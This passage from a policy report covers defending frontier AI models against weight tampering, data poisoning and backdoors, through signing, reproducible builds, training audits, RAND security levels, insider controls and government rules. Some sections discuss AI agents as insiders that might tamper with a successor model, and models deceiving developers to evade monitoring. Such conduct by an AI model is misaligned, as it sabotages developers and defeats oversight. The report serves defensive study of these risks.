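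Developers can reduce the need for this trust. If a developer publishes the loader's source code and a build process that always gives the same result, anyone can build the loader and compare it with the version in use. Anthropic is also exploring arrangements in which outside organisations check the code and run their own keyservers, so that no single administrator could release every key.

A recent incident suggests that protected hardware doesn't make a whole service secure, which is a reason not to rely on it too heavily. Miller describes a campaign in which researchers planted fake secrets in requests to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, then disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which runs models only in protected environments. The evidence is limited because three companies is a tiny sample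 and the campaign looked for leaked data, not altered weights.

### When users run a different file

Many people never run the weights that the developer signed. To fit a model onto a smaller computer, they download a quantised version, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Quantising a model changes nearly every byte, so the original signature no longer applies. Someone other than the developer usually makes the quantised version. That person can sign it, but their signature shows only who made the file, not whether it is a faithful copy of the original.

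Checking a converted model requires repeating the conversion and comparing hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most downloaded collections of models on Hugging Face in GGUF, a popular format for quantised models. Two had no usable weights file. None of the other 198 recorded enough about the conversion software for an outsider to repeat the conversion exactly, partly because the format has no place for this information.

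Liu and Tsai tried anyway to reproduce the quantised files in four of the collections. The published descriptions weren't enough to reproduce any of the main 4-bit files. The problem was mostly poor record-keeping, because once they had worked out two missing details, they could reproduce seven of eight quantised files exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another.

Different machines can round numbers slightly differently, but this looks fixable with little harm to the model's predictions. One software setting made the results identical on every platform tested, and it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.06%.

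If the results aren't identical, a checker has to decide how much difference to tolerate. Requiring an exact match is much safer. In Liu and Tsai's tests, randomly placed changes to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as ordinary rounding differences, and a targeted edit escaped the statistical test.

Frontier developers often compress their own models to make them cheaper to serve, so they face the same problem internally. A developer could sign a record that links the hashes of the original and compressed weights to the conversion settings, then have a separate team repeat the conversion.

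### Why training is harder to verify

A finished model has one correct hash, but during training the weights change at every step. Nobody knows in advance what they should be after, say, step 40,000, so there is no fixed reference to compare them with.

Saving a full 2-terabyte snapshot of the trillion-weight model at each of 100,000 training steps would take 200 petabytes of storage. A 32-byte hash of each snapshot would take only 3.2 megabytes in total. A reasonable compromise is to log a hash at every step and save a full checkpoint every thousand steps. The 100 checkpoints would take 200 terabytes, or several times more if the developer also saves the extra numbers it needs to resume training.

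Suppose an insider later edits the checkpoint from step 40,000. Its hash will no longer match the one in the log, so the developer can detect the edit as long as the insider couldn't change the log too. Giving a copy of the log to an outside organisation would help reveal such changes. If each entry also includes the previous entry's hash, nobody can alter an old entry without changing all the later ones.

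But hashes alone can't show that training produced one set of weights from the previous set. If an insider replaced the weights between two steps, the log would record the hash of the replacement. Weights also can't be recovered from a hash, so an investigator who has only hashes can't test an earlier version of the model for a backdoor.

### Rerunning part of the training

An auditor can check that a checkpoint came from the previous one by repeating the recorded steps and comparing the result, which is also how they can check a logged change to the training data. Rerunning everything would double the cost of training, so the auditor would probably rerun only a few segments chosen at random.

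Rerunning five of 100 segments would add about 5% to the computing bill, which for Olmo 3 would mean a little over two days on the original cluster. If an insider had interfered with only one segment, the auditor would have a 5% chance of picking it. If the interference affected 20 segments, the chance of picking at least one would rise to about 68%. Spot checks are therefore fairly good at catching prolonged interference, but to reliably catch a single swap, the auditor would have to rerun nearly everything.

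In the 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit proposed an early version of this idea. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory for inspectors to retrieve, and the developer would have to show the inspectors a training run that accounted for the snapshot. Shavit's aim was to let governments enforce rules on large training runs, including international ones, not to find backdoors.

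In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud looked for ways to check what data a developer had used. A model briefly does unusually well on examples it has just been trained on, so an auditor can test whether a checkpoint does unusually well on the data that the developer lists for the preceding steps. In their experiments, the checks caught a wide range of faked training histories, including every attack known from earlier work. But this kind of test is best at confirming that the listed data was used, and it seems much less likely to reveal a few hundred poisoned documents that the developer or an insider left off the list.

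Some practical obstacles have become smaller since then. Gan and Ghodsi's faster hashing makes it more realistic to log every step, especially if each chip hashes its own share of the weights. Liu and Tsai showed that some of the processing after training can be repeated exactly. Besides the quantised files, they reproduced one publisher's 16-bit file from the original developer's checkpoint. But they failed to reproduce an older release, which also depended on the type of processor instructions its maker had used.

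Training is much harder to repeat exactly than quantisation. Thousands of chips add up numbers in an order that can vary between runs, which changes the rounding. Each step builds on the last, so tiny differences can grow. An auditor who allows for these differences also leaves room for small edits, as Liu and Tsai found with quantised files. Developers can force their chips to work in a fixed order, but this usually slows training.

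A developer could also train the model inside a protected environment, where hardware attests to the code and data as training proceeds. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention this as an option for the most dangerous models, but their paper doesn't give a design. The protection would have to cover the whole training cluster, and their design for inference leaves even the links between AI chips out of scope.

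Even a perfect record of training wouldn't rule out a backdoor. If the training data contained poisoned web pages, an auditor who reran the process exactly would get the same backdoored model.

### Miasma: valid signatures on malicious software

A signature shows who approved a file, not that the file is harmless. For example, in June 2026 a computer worm called Miasma spread through npm, a public registry from which programmers download ready-made JavaScript packages. Microsoft (2026) found malicious code in more than 90 versions of 32 packages published by the American software company Red Hat. The code stole passwords and keys from the computers that installed it, then used them to infect more packages.

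The attackers had compromised the automated system that builds and publishes Red Hat's packages. Because the attackers published through the company's normal process, the malicious versions carried what Microsoft calls "authentic provenance signatures". Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) confirms that someone used a compromised account to insert the code, but doesn't mention the signatures.

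Microsoft describes the provenance on packages that the worm infected later as "forged", but probably nobody broke the cryptography, since Microsoft also reports that the worm obtained the signatures through Sigstore. SLSA (2026), the project behind the provenance standard, explains more fully how a similar worm worked in May. That worm infected more than 170 packages, including some from the French AI company Mistral. The attackers used a real publishing credential. The signed records correctly named the project and the build process, and nobody could have told them apart from legitimate ones.

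SLSA argues that stricter separation between builds would have stopped the May attack. It adds that the publishing runs ended in an error, so an alert for packages published by failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes. But it acknowledges that no provenance record can show whether the code was what its makers intended.

Neither worm tampered with a model's weights, but the same method could work on them. If a developer's systems automatically sign whatever comes out of training, an intruder who changes the weights just before signing gets a valid signature without stealing the key. Requiring a person to approve each signature would help, but how much depends on who can approve a release and what they check first.

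SLSA recommends having independent groups rebuild a software package from its source code to see whether they get the same file. This is cheap for a small JavaScript library but much less practical for a frontier model, because the groups would need access to all of the developer's data and would have to pay to repeat the whole training run.

Hashes are still useful once someone has discovered an attack. Microsoft published the hashes of several malicious Miasma files so that organisations could search their own computers for them. A developer that found a backdoor in one version of its model could similarly use that version's hash to find every server holding a copy. If it had also kept the attestation reports, it could work out which customers had used that version and on which days.

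## What would it take to keep out a top intelligence service?

Keeping a top intelligence service away from a frontier model would take isolated data centres, new chip features, strict staff vetting, and rules that stop any one person from changing the model alone. Security specialists have specified much of this, but some of it depends on unfinished research. They have given more thought to theft than to tampering, and a defence against one doesn't always work against the other.

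### RAND's five security levels

Most of this work uses a scale from RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts for its report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each security level (SL) is defined by the strongest attackers a system should withstand. An SL1 system should withstand amateurs, and an SL2 system should withstand professional hackers who make a moderate effort or go after easy targets. SL3 is the first level that covers malicious employees.

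| Level | Attackers | Size of one operation | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious employees | About 10 people and $1 million | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading intelligence services, in their standard operations | About 100 people and $10 million | 4 |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | About 1,000 people and $1 billion, over several years | 8 |

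The SL5 budget comes on top of tools and access that a state has built up over decades. RAND estimates that the top states can mount more than 100 SL4 operations a year, but only a handful of SL5 operations. SL4 might therefore be enough for a company that no state considers a priority, but it is risky for a frontier AI developer to assume that it is such a company.

RAND's experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

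### Where protection against theft falls short

RAND limited its report to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It listed 38 methods of attack and deliberately left out data poisoning. Many of the measures it recommends also help against tampering, because a thief and a tamperer often have to get into the same systems.

| RAND measure | Effect on theft | Effect on tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access to the weights (SL3) | Leaves fewer people to recruit or hack | The same |
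| Approval by several people for sensitive actions (SL3) | Stops one person from copying the weights | Stops one person from changing them, if the rule covers changes |
| Regular comparison of systems with a clean reference (SL3) | Can reveal an intruder's software | The same, and can reveal altered weights if the reference includes them |
| Hardware limit on outgoing data (SL4) | Makes copying very slow | Little direct effect |
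| Completely isolated network (SL5) | Leaves few ways to get the weights out | Keeps out intruders, but not poisoned data that staff bring in |
| Answers that always take the same time (SL5) | Stops timing from leaking information | None |

Limiting how fast data can leave a system protects a model better against theft than against tampering. If hardware let out only 100 kilobytes a second, copying all 2 terabytes of a trillion-weight model would take about 230 days. But someone who changes the weights in place doesn't need to take anything out, and an edit to a few neurons, like the one Microsoft's researchers made, would require sending very little data in. The limit does help indirectly against replacing the model with an altered copy, because an attacker would probably have to steal the original first.

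Preventing theft and preventing tampering can also conflict. RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, since a forgotten copy is easy to steal. But keeping copies in several places helps prevent tampering, because one person can't alter them all. A company could keep few copies of the weights and distribute their hashes widely, though it would still need a well-protected backup to restore a damaged model.

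The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* concludes that ordinary data-centre standards don't sufficiently cover the integrity of model checkpoints.

### Stopping one person from changing a model

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to work out what SL5 requires in practice. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), makes integrity an explicit aim alongside secrecy and availability.

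The draft requires two people to authorise critical operations on a protected model. For operations on the weights, at least one must be a custodian, someone with the highest level of vetting. The company should enforce this technically, for example by giving each person only part of a cryptographic key.

Suppose 50 people can change a model's weights, and each has a 1% chance of secretly working for a foreign state. There is about a 39% chance that at least one does, but only a 9% chance that at least two do. With 10 people, these chances fall to about 10% and 0.4%. Requiring two people for each change would help less than these figures suggest, because the first recruit could enlist or trick a colleague. The draft repeats official US advice to consider rotating these duties, which makes collusion harder.

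The company also has to separate duties. If the engineer who changes the training code can also sign the release and edit the logs, an intelligence service that recruits that one engineer can tamper with the model and hide the evidence. Logs should go to a system that the engineer's administrators can't alter. RAND's SL4 measures include protecting monitoring logs in hardware.

The systems that build and sign software need isolation too, since the Miasma attackers got valid signatures by taking over Red Hat's publishing process. Under the SL5 draft, machines with direct access to protected weights run only tested and signed code, and engineers can't write and run code interactively on them. These rules would make it hard for an intruder to run a program that edits the weights.

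### Vetting and watching staff

Thiergart and colleagues sort jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's security clearance questionnaire, and the company interviews references for the top two levels. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. People in more sensitive jobs also have to report foreign contacts, give notice of travel and accept restrictions after they leave. Only custodians can enter the most secure areas without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times.

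An insider-threat programme continues after hiring and brings together security, legal and human-resources staff, who can suspend someone's access when warning signs appear. The official US guidance reproduced in the draft cites compelling evidence that conflicts with colleagues and other signs of discontent come before some insider crimes. Watching for such signs might have helped in the ByteDance case, if the company's account of the intern's grievance is right. It would help less against a contented employee whom a foreign service has paid or blackmailed.

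A company also can't investigate people the way a government can. The draft restricts checks to sources that private employers can lawfully use and leaves open whether such checks are enough for SL5. State laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely an employer can monitor its staff.

### What the SL5 draft leaves unsolved

The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Its draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

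In the proposed design, developers train and use their most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Within it, "weight enclaves" hold the systems that handle the weights directly, and each enclave has to fit inside one facility. Staff would move any large amount of data between enclaves on encrypted drives carried by hand, so training one model across several sites might become infeasible.

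Three problems remain open:

- **Poisoned data.** Outside data waits in a separate area until it passes screening. But Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers. A state could still publish poisoned text and rely on the developer's staff to carry it into the isolated network.
- **Chips.** The draft wants AI chips that protect the weights even when an intruder controls the computer around them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips partly depend on that computer's main processor, and the threat models for commercial chips exclude physical attacks. Adding the missing features takes years, so developers have to persuade chip makers early.
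- **Long-distance links.** The draft calls for two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites. It is unclear whether even this would keep out the strongest states.

The isolated network has no public access, so a coding model offered to customers would have to run somewhere else. An attacker could tamper with that copy without entering the network.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) covers models that have finished training. It describes SL5 facilities that protect the weights from tampering as well as theft, using strict separation between systems, one-way data links and mathematical verification of critical components. RAND says companies could build such facilities today with proven technology.

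This is more optimistic than RAND's 2024 conclusion, probably because the task is much narrower. The facilities have fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes a similarly custom-built approach with no networking and few people on site. Fixed software helps protect integrity because any unexpected change is suspicious. But it wouldn't suit a company that updates its products every week, and RAND recommends the facilities mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The facilities also wouldn't remove a backdoor the model learned in training.

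The cost of reaching SL5 is very uncertain. Jeffrey Ladish, who once worked on security at Anthropic, guessed in a February 2024 talk that it would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but stressed that this wasn't a well-calibrated estimate. The cost will depend partly on timing, because adding security to a finished building costs more than designing it in. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that the data centres now being built are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers.

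### What developers promise

Anthropic has published a lot about its security, but its commitments have focused on theft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company's security standard aims to protect weights "from being illicitly obtained".

That standard also excludes some of the most dangerous insiders. In May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote in its safety policy so that the standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders or insiders whom a state has compromised. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. An intelligence service would try to recruit the very people the standard leaves out. Anthropic is open about this limit, but it means that meeting the standard is only weak evidence of resistance to state spies.

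Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Anthropic now argues that if it slowed down alone, less responsible companies could take the lead. According to an unofficial summary, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The summary adds that Anthropic may be unable to meet the higher security requirements alone, and cites RAND's 2024 conclusion about SL5.

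Public information about the other two leading American developers, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, is less specific about tampering. Google DeepMind's first safety framework, from 2024, put the first step above its normal security at roughly SL3, which implies that its normal security was lower at the time. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's security chief, a former Google DeepMind security chief and several Anthropic staff for informing the SL5 draft. They add that this doesn't imply endorsement, and it doesn't commit the companies to following the draft.

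### What outsiders have checked

A promise to protect a model is much weaker evidence of security than a test by someone who tried to break in. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three companies say they intend to explore oversight, for example by third parties or boards, which falls well short of agreeing to a security inspection.

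Anthropic has since let outsiders review some of its claims. In February 2026 it published a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. According to SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing*, the report examined whether the model might put backdoors into code or poison the training data of future models. METR (2026) reviewed the report with access to some evidence that Anthropic hadn't made public.

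This was a real outside check, but it did not cover a foreign agent editing the weights. The report is about harm caused largely by the model's own actions and leaves out threats that involve deliberate harm by people.

Later disclosures suggest that Anthropic's defences against insiders have gaps. Its monitoring doesn't yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a separate incident at companies that label data for Anthropic, where a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including one of Anthropic's most capable.

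Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but by then it had been open for several weeks. Nobody took any weights or entered the company's core networks, and there is no suggestion that the contractors altered training data. Still, data suppliers are one way into post-training, and here some of their workers got around their limits without Anthropic noticing.

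In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, RAND researchers Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) considered what stronger checks might look like by studying seven US systems for enforcing security rules in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals. They judged that self-regulation would provide the least security and place the least burden on companies, while government-enforced standards, with inspections and government hackers testing the defences, would provide the most security and place the greatest burden on companies. These ratings are informed judgements, since nobody has yet compared the options on AI developers.

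### Slower research and more powerful insiders

Researchers at an AI company want to try many ideas quickly, and most of these controls slow them down. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures likely to hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or infeasible.

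Better tools could ease the conflict. RAND suggests having researchers work through restricted interfaces that let them use a model but not copy its weights. To prevent tampering, the interfaces would also have to block unapproved changes to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues apply the strictest rules only inside the weight enclaves. Elsewhere on the isolated network, researchers can run code that hasn't had full human review, as long as it stays in a confined environment.

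Even so, a company that adopts SL5 alone will probably move more slowly than its rivals. Ladish thought commercial incentives might take some companies as far as SL4, but not to SL5. This competitive disadvantage is a good argument for common requirements or public money. It is a weaker reason to reject controls that affect only a few actions, such as shared approval for releases.

Keeping research ideas secret by dividing knowledge among staff hinders spies but leaves fewer honest employees able to recognise tampering, as does dividing the work on data filters. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which extends RAND's levels to the research ideas behind a model, treats dividing knowledge as a core principle. Some of its measures also restrict remote work, travel and communication.

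Two-person approval also does little to protect against an executive who can fire both people. The SL5 draft lets a company's own security chief certify its secure facilities, though it asks whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. An outside organisation could hold a copy of the logs or one of the keys needed for a release, but it would become a target for foreign spies too.

### AI agents as insiders

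AI companies increasingly use agents to write code and run experiments, which gives software the kind of access that only staff used to have. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, June 2026) argues that governments should treat such agents as potential insider threats. Insiders are dangerous because they have authorised access and can do harm, intentionally or by mistake, and both can be true of an agent. But most existing insider-threat rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover agents.

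Their memo is about government agencies, but its argument applies at least as strongly to an AI developer whose agents help build the next model. An agent could tamper with that model because of a goal it acquired by accident, or because a state planted a backdoor in the agent.

The risk from AI agents differs in important ways from the risk posed by people, although Pistillo and colleagues call the two "functionally indistinguishable". A company can test an agent thousands of times before giving it access, record everything it does and shut it down at once, none of which it can do to an employee. But background checks and the threat of prison don't work on an agent, and a single compromised model can run as thousands of copies.

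Copies of a model also undermine shared approval. If one copy of a backdoored model writes a change and another reviews it, their two approvals amount to only one independent judgement. At least one approver should be a person or a substantially different model.

Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing AI agents in the settings where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that limit the damage if both testing and monitoring fail. Anthropic already monitors how its staff use its coding agent and the code changes they submit. Thiergart and colleagues count compromised and misaligned models as a distinct kind of insider, but leave measures specific to misaligned models to later versions of their standard.

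The draft keeps experiments run by agents outside the weight enclaves. But an agent helping to train the next model will sometimes write code that has to run inside them. Someone must test and approve that code first, which adds to the work of already busy reviewers.

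## What do governments require and recommend?

Governments have started to regulate tampering with AI models, mostly by making developers describe their own defences. California requires the largest developers to publish how they protect their weights from unauthorised changes, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. A European Union law names data poisoning, but the relevant duties don't begin until December 2027. None of these laws specifically requires a frontier developer to search a finished model for backdoors or prove which weights it is running. Official guidance goes into more detail, but most of it is voluntary.

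### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If a developer of such a model has annual revenue above $500 million, it must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights "from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025).

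This wording covers both tampering and theft, whether by employees or outside hackers. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same phrase. The three laws share a template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out, but their deadlines differ.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
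|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but safety frameworks only from 1 January 2028 |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| First yearly summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets the three states' laws as covering any developer whose models are available to users there. That would include Chinese companies with large enough models.

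None of the laws sets a minimum level of security, so a developer could comply by promising very little and keeping that promise. In New York, a developer that promised strict controls and fell short could be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Developers are also allowed to redact their published frameworks to protect their cybersecurity, so outsiders may see little of the part about weights.

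Illinois's audit requirement should make it riskier for developers to promise safeguards they don't follow. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, must get access to unredacted documents, and must assess the developer's internal controls. If a company's framework promised that two people approve every change to the weights, an auditor could discover that one engineer can make changes alone. But the audit only checks whether the company complies with the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework. It doesn't test the model for backdoors.

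New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement of ownership. A privately held company must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, which could reveal an investment by a foreign state but not an employee that state has recruited.

### When does tampering have to be reported?

Under all three state laws, an unauthorised change to a frontier model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service edited a coding model's weights so that it wrote flawed code, then used the flaws to steal the plans of a new aircraft, the developer wouldn't have to report the edit on this ground, because nobody was hurt.

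Another ground is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. If the model only wrote the flawed code and human spies carried out the attack, the developer could argue that this ground doesn't apply either.

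A developer might have to report a secret loyalty sooner than a fixed backdoor. The laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody has been hurt, as long as the deception happens outside a test and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

If a developer unknowingly trains on poisoned web pages, it is unclear whether the resulting weights count as modified without authorisation, because the developer authorised the training run.

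The public may not hear about a reported case, because incident reports are exempt from public-records laws and the yearly summaries are anonymised. But the states can pass reports to the federal government, whose intelligence agencies might recognise the attacker. That would be a good reason to require a confidential report of any unauthorised change to a frontier model's weights, even if it hasn't hurt anyone.

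### The European Union

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act has the clearest language on tampering. It requires "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or to run critical infrastructure, to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" (reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*). Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and "model poisoning" (tampering with pre-trained components).

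This language has two gaps. A company that plants a backdoor in its own product, perhaps under pressure from its government, is not obviously an "unauthorised third party". The duty also falls on the maker of the high-risk system, who may have bought the underlying model from someone else without being able to inspect its training data.

An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including this duty (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is due to provide the technical detail but is still a draft. Its published scope repeats the Act's list of attacks.

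Separate rules cover the general-purpose models that frontier developers make. These rules began to apply on 2 August 2025, with the European Commission enforcing them from 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A developer can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice.

The code focuses more on theft than on tampering. Its security commitment, as reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), addresses risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". An intruder would normally need unauthorised access to edit the weights, so the commitment helps against tampering, but it doesn't list tampering itself as a risk.

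The code also exempts any model less capable than at least one open-weight model. This exemption makes sense for theft, since there is little point in stealing a model when a better one is free to download, but it makes much less sense for tampering. If a bank uses a mid-range model to write its software, a backdoor in that model could harm the bank even if a better model is free to download.

The detailed measures in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) would still hinder a tamperer. Developers should keep a register of every stored copy of their unreleased weights, encrypt those copies, do background checks on anyone who might reasonably get read or write access, and use attested hardware "as appropriate". Only one measure, "checking training data for indications of tampering", is aimed directly at sabotage of training. The code doesn't set a standard for how good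 those checks must be, and it doesn't include signing weights or verifying the signatures.

### Federal policy in the United States

Congress dealt with tampering more directly in its rules for the military. The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires. The framework has to address insiders, data poisoning, tampering and theft, and the department is to write it into its contracts. A developer that wants military business would then have to meet the department's standard instead of choosing its own. But the framework need not protect the versions of a model that everyone else uses.

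The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which is policy rather than law, gave the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, the task of assessing foreign models for possible backdoors. CAISI has since evaluated several Chinese models, but its published evaluations include little testing for backdoors. It could run published scanners on the Chinese models whose weights it downloads and report the results, including how often the scanners miss backdoors planted as a test.

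A later executive order set up a voluntary regime for frontier models. According to Crowell & Moring, the order lets the NSA director decide how much computing power brings a model within the regime.

### Guidance that developers can ignore

US and allied agencies have published advice on protecting AI systems from tampering. The NSA's data-security guidance and the eight-country guidance on AI supply chains recommend keeping signed records of data and choosing trusted suppliers. A 2024 publication from NIST, the US standards agency, advises developers to confirm the integrity of training data before using it. Britain's voluntary code on the cyber security of AI, published in January 2025, tells developers to publish hashes of the model components they share so others can check them.

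In August 2025 NIST also proposed "overlays" that adapt its main catalogue of security controls to AI. They could matter more than another list of good practices, because federal agencies already must use that catalogue for their own computer systems.

A company in a hurry can skip voluntary advice. The state laws partly address this by requiring a developer's safety framework to describe how it incorporates national and international standards. If NIST published a standard on preventing tampering, a large developer would have to explain publicly what it was doing to follow it. The developer could still do very little, but customers and journalists could compare its explanation with its rivals'.

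China has issued similar warnings. In September 2024, a Chinese standards committee published an AI safety framework that lists tampering with a model's parameters, including inserting backdoors, among the risks. In August 2025, the Ministry of State Security warned the public about poisoned training data. Both governments therefore regard these attacks as a threat to their own systems, though this doesn't show that either would refrain from using them.

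### Banerjee and Aarne's four proposals

Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies can't solve this problem alone, because they lack experience defending against intelligence services and face too much competition to slow down. Their four proposals would give the US government a larger role, mostly without new regulation.

The government would run exercises in which it pays expert teams to attack AI companies and see whether they can compromise a model. The precedent is Eligible Receiver 97, a classified 1997 military exercise in which an NSA team simulated attacks on US military networks and critical infrastructure, using only publicly available tools and ordinary equipment. The defences proved inadequate, and the findings prompted the creation of what eventually became US Cyber Command.

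Banerjee and Aarne propose splitting the work between intelligence agencies and private firms, because few people are expert in both spying and machine learning. Teams from the agencies would try to break into data stores, computing clusters and development systems. The private firms would start with access already granted and try to sabotage or backdoor a model on separate test systems. They would have full access and knowledge of the defences in early rounds, and less of both in later rounds. This would reveal the minimum defences a company needs, which is a better basis for a security standard than expert opinion.

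The 1997 exercise is an imperfect guide because a team usually knows quickly whether a break-in worked, whereas testing poisoned web text requires training a model on it and then post-training the result. Banerjee and Aarne admit they don't know how to test this kind of attack. Splitting the exercise also fails to test whether a company would connect a strange login in March with a strange change to its training data in May. At least one exercise should run the whole attack, even if only on a small model.

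They suggest starting with one or two volunteer companies and adding two or three in the second year. By the third year, the exercises could become compulsory for developers that have large federal contracts or count as critical infrastructure.

NIST and CAISI would write voluntary standards covering both theft and tampering, with three levels of protection matching RAND's SL3 to SL5. Developers would track where data came from, require several people to authorise sensitive actions, and regularly check that the weights in use match a signed hash. Developers would also give users proof of which model and standing instructions they were using.

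A combined standard would spare companies from following two overlapping sets of rules. Its writers would also have to resolve conflicts between the two sets, such as how many copies of the weights to keep. Banerjee and Aarne would postpone the SL5 level until the necessary technology exists.

**Shared intelligence.** The Department of Homeland Security would run a centre where AI developers, data-centre operators and security agencies warn one another about attacks. The AI Action Plan already calls for an AI information-sharing centre, but Banerjee and Aarne object that that centre is meant for critical industries that use AI and leaves out AI developers.

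This proposal seems especially useful against poisoned web text, because developers collect many of the same public web pages. If one company found a poisoned site, the others could remove it from their data before their next training runs. The obstacle is partly legal. Banerjee and Aarne warn that existing antitrust protections may not cover sharing information about attacks such as data poisoning, so they want the department to create an explicit exemption. The big developers already share some information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but the government does not take part.

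Government research agencies would hire three programme managers, one each for detecting tampered models, securing AI infrastructure, and getting useful work from models that might be compromised. The detection programme would follow on from TrojAI. To attract good people, the agencies would open an office in the San Francisco Bay Area, allow part-time work, and borrow researchers from AI companies for six to twelve months at a time. Those researchers would need careful vetting, because they would know both a company's defences and the government's best detection methods.

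Research is the slowest of the four but the hardest to replace, because a standard can't require a reliable test for backdoors until somebody invents one. Shared intelligence could start soonest and would probably cost the least.

### Bills before Congress

Three major bills or drafts would give the US federal government more power over frontier AI, but none had become law as of early December 2026. Transformer, a news publication on AI policy, describes them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

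Evaluation before release would help against crude tampering, but a narrow backdoor could pass the government's tests as easily as the developer's. One of the proposals, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might be able to examine training as well as the finished model. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The risk of having to pay for damage caused by a backdoored model would give developers a strong reason to prevent tampering, although a victim would still have to trace the damage to the model. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

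### Bans on foreign models

Governments can also protect themselves by restricting which AI products they buy and use. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025, and the US defence act for 2026 restricts the Defense Department's use of AI from DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer.

A defence ministry can reasonably ban Chinese models as a precaution, even without proof of tampering. The Chinese government could press a developer to add a backdoor, nobody has a reliable way to rule one out, and the ministry can usually buy an alternative.

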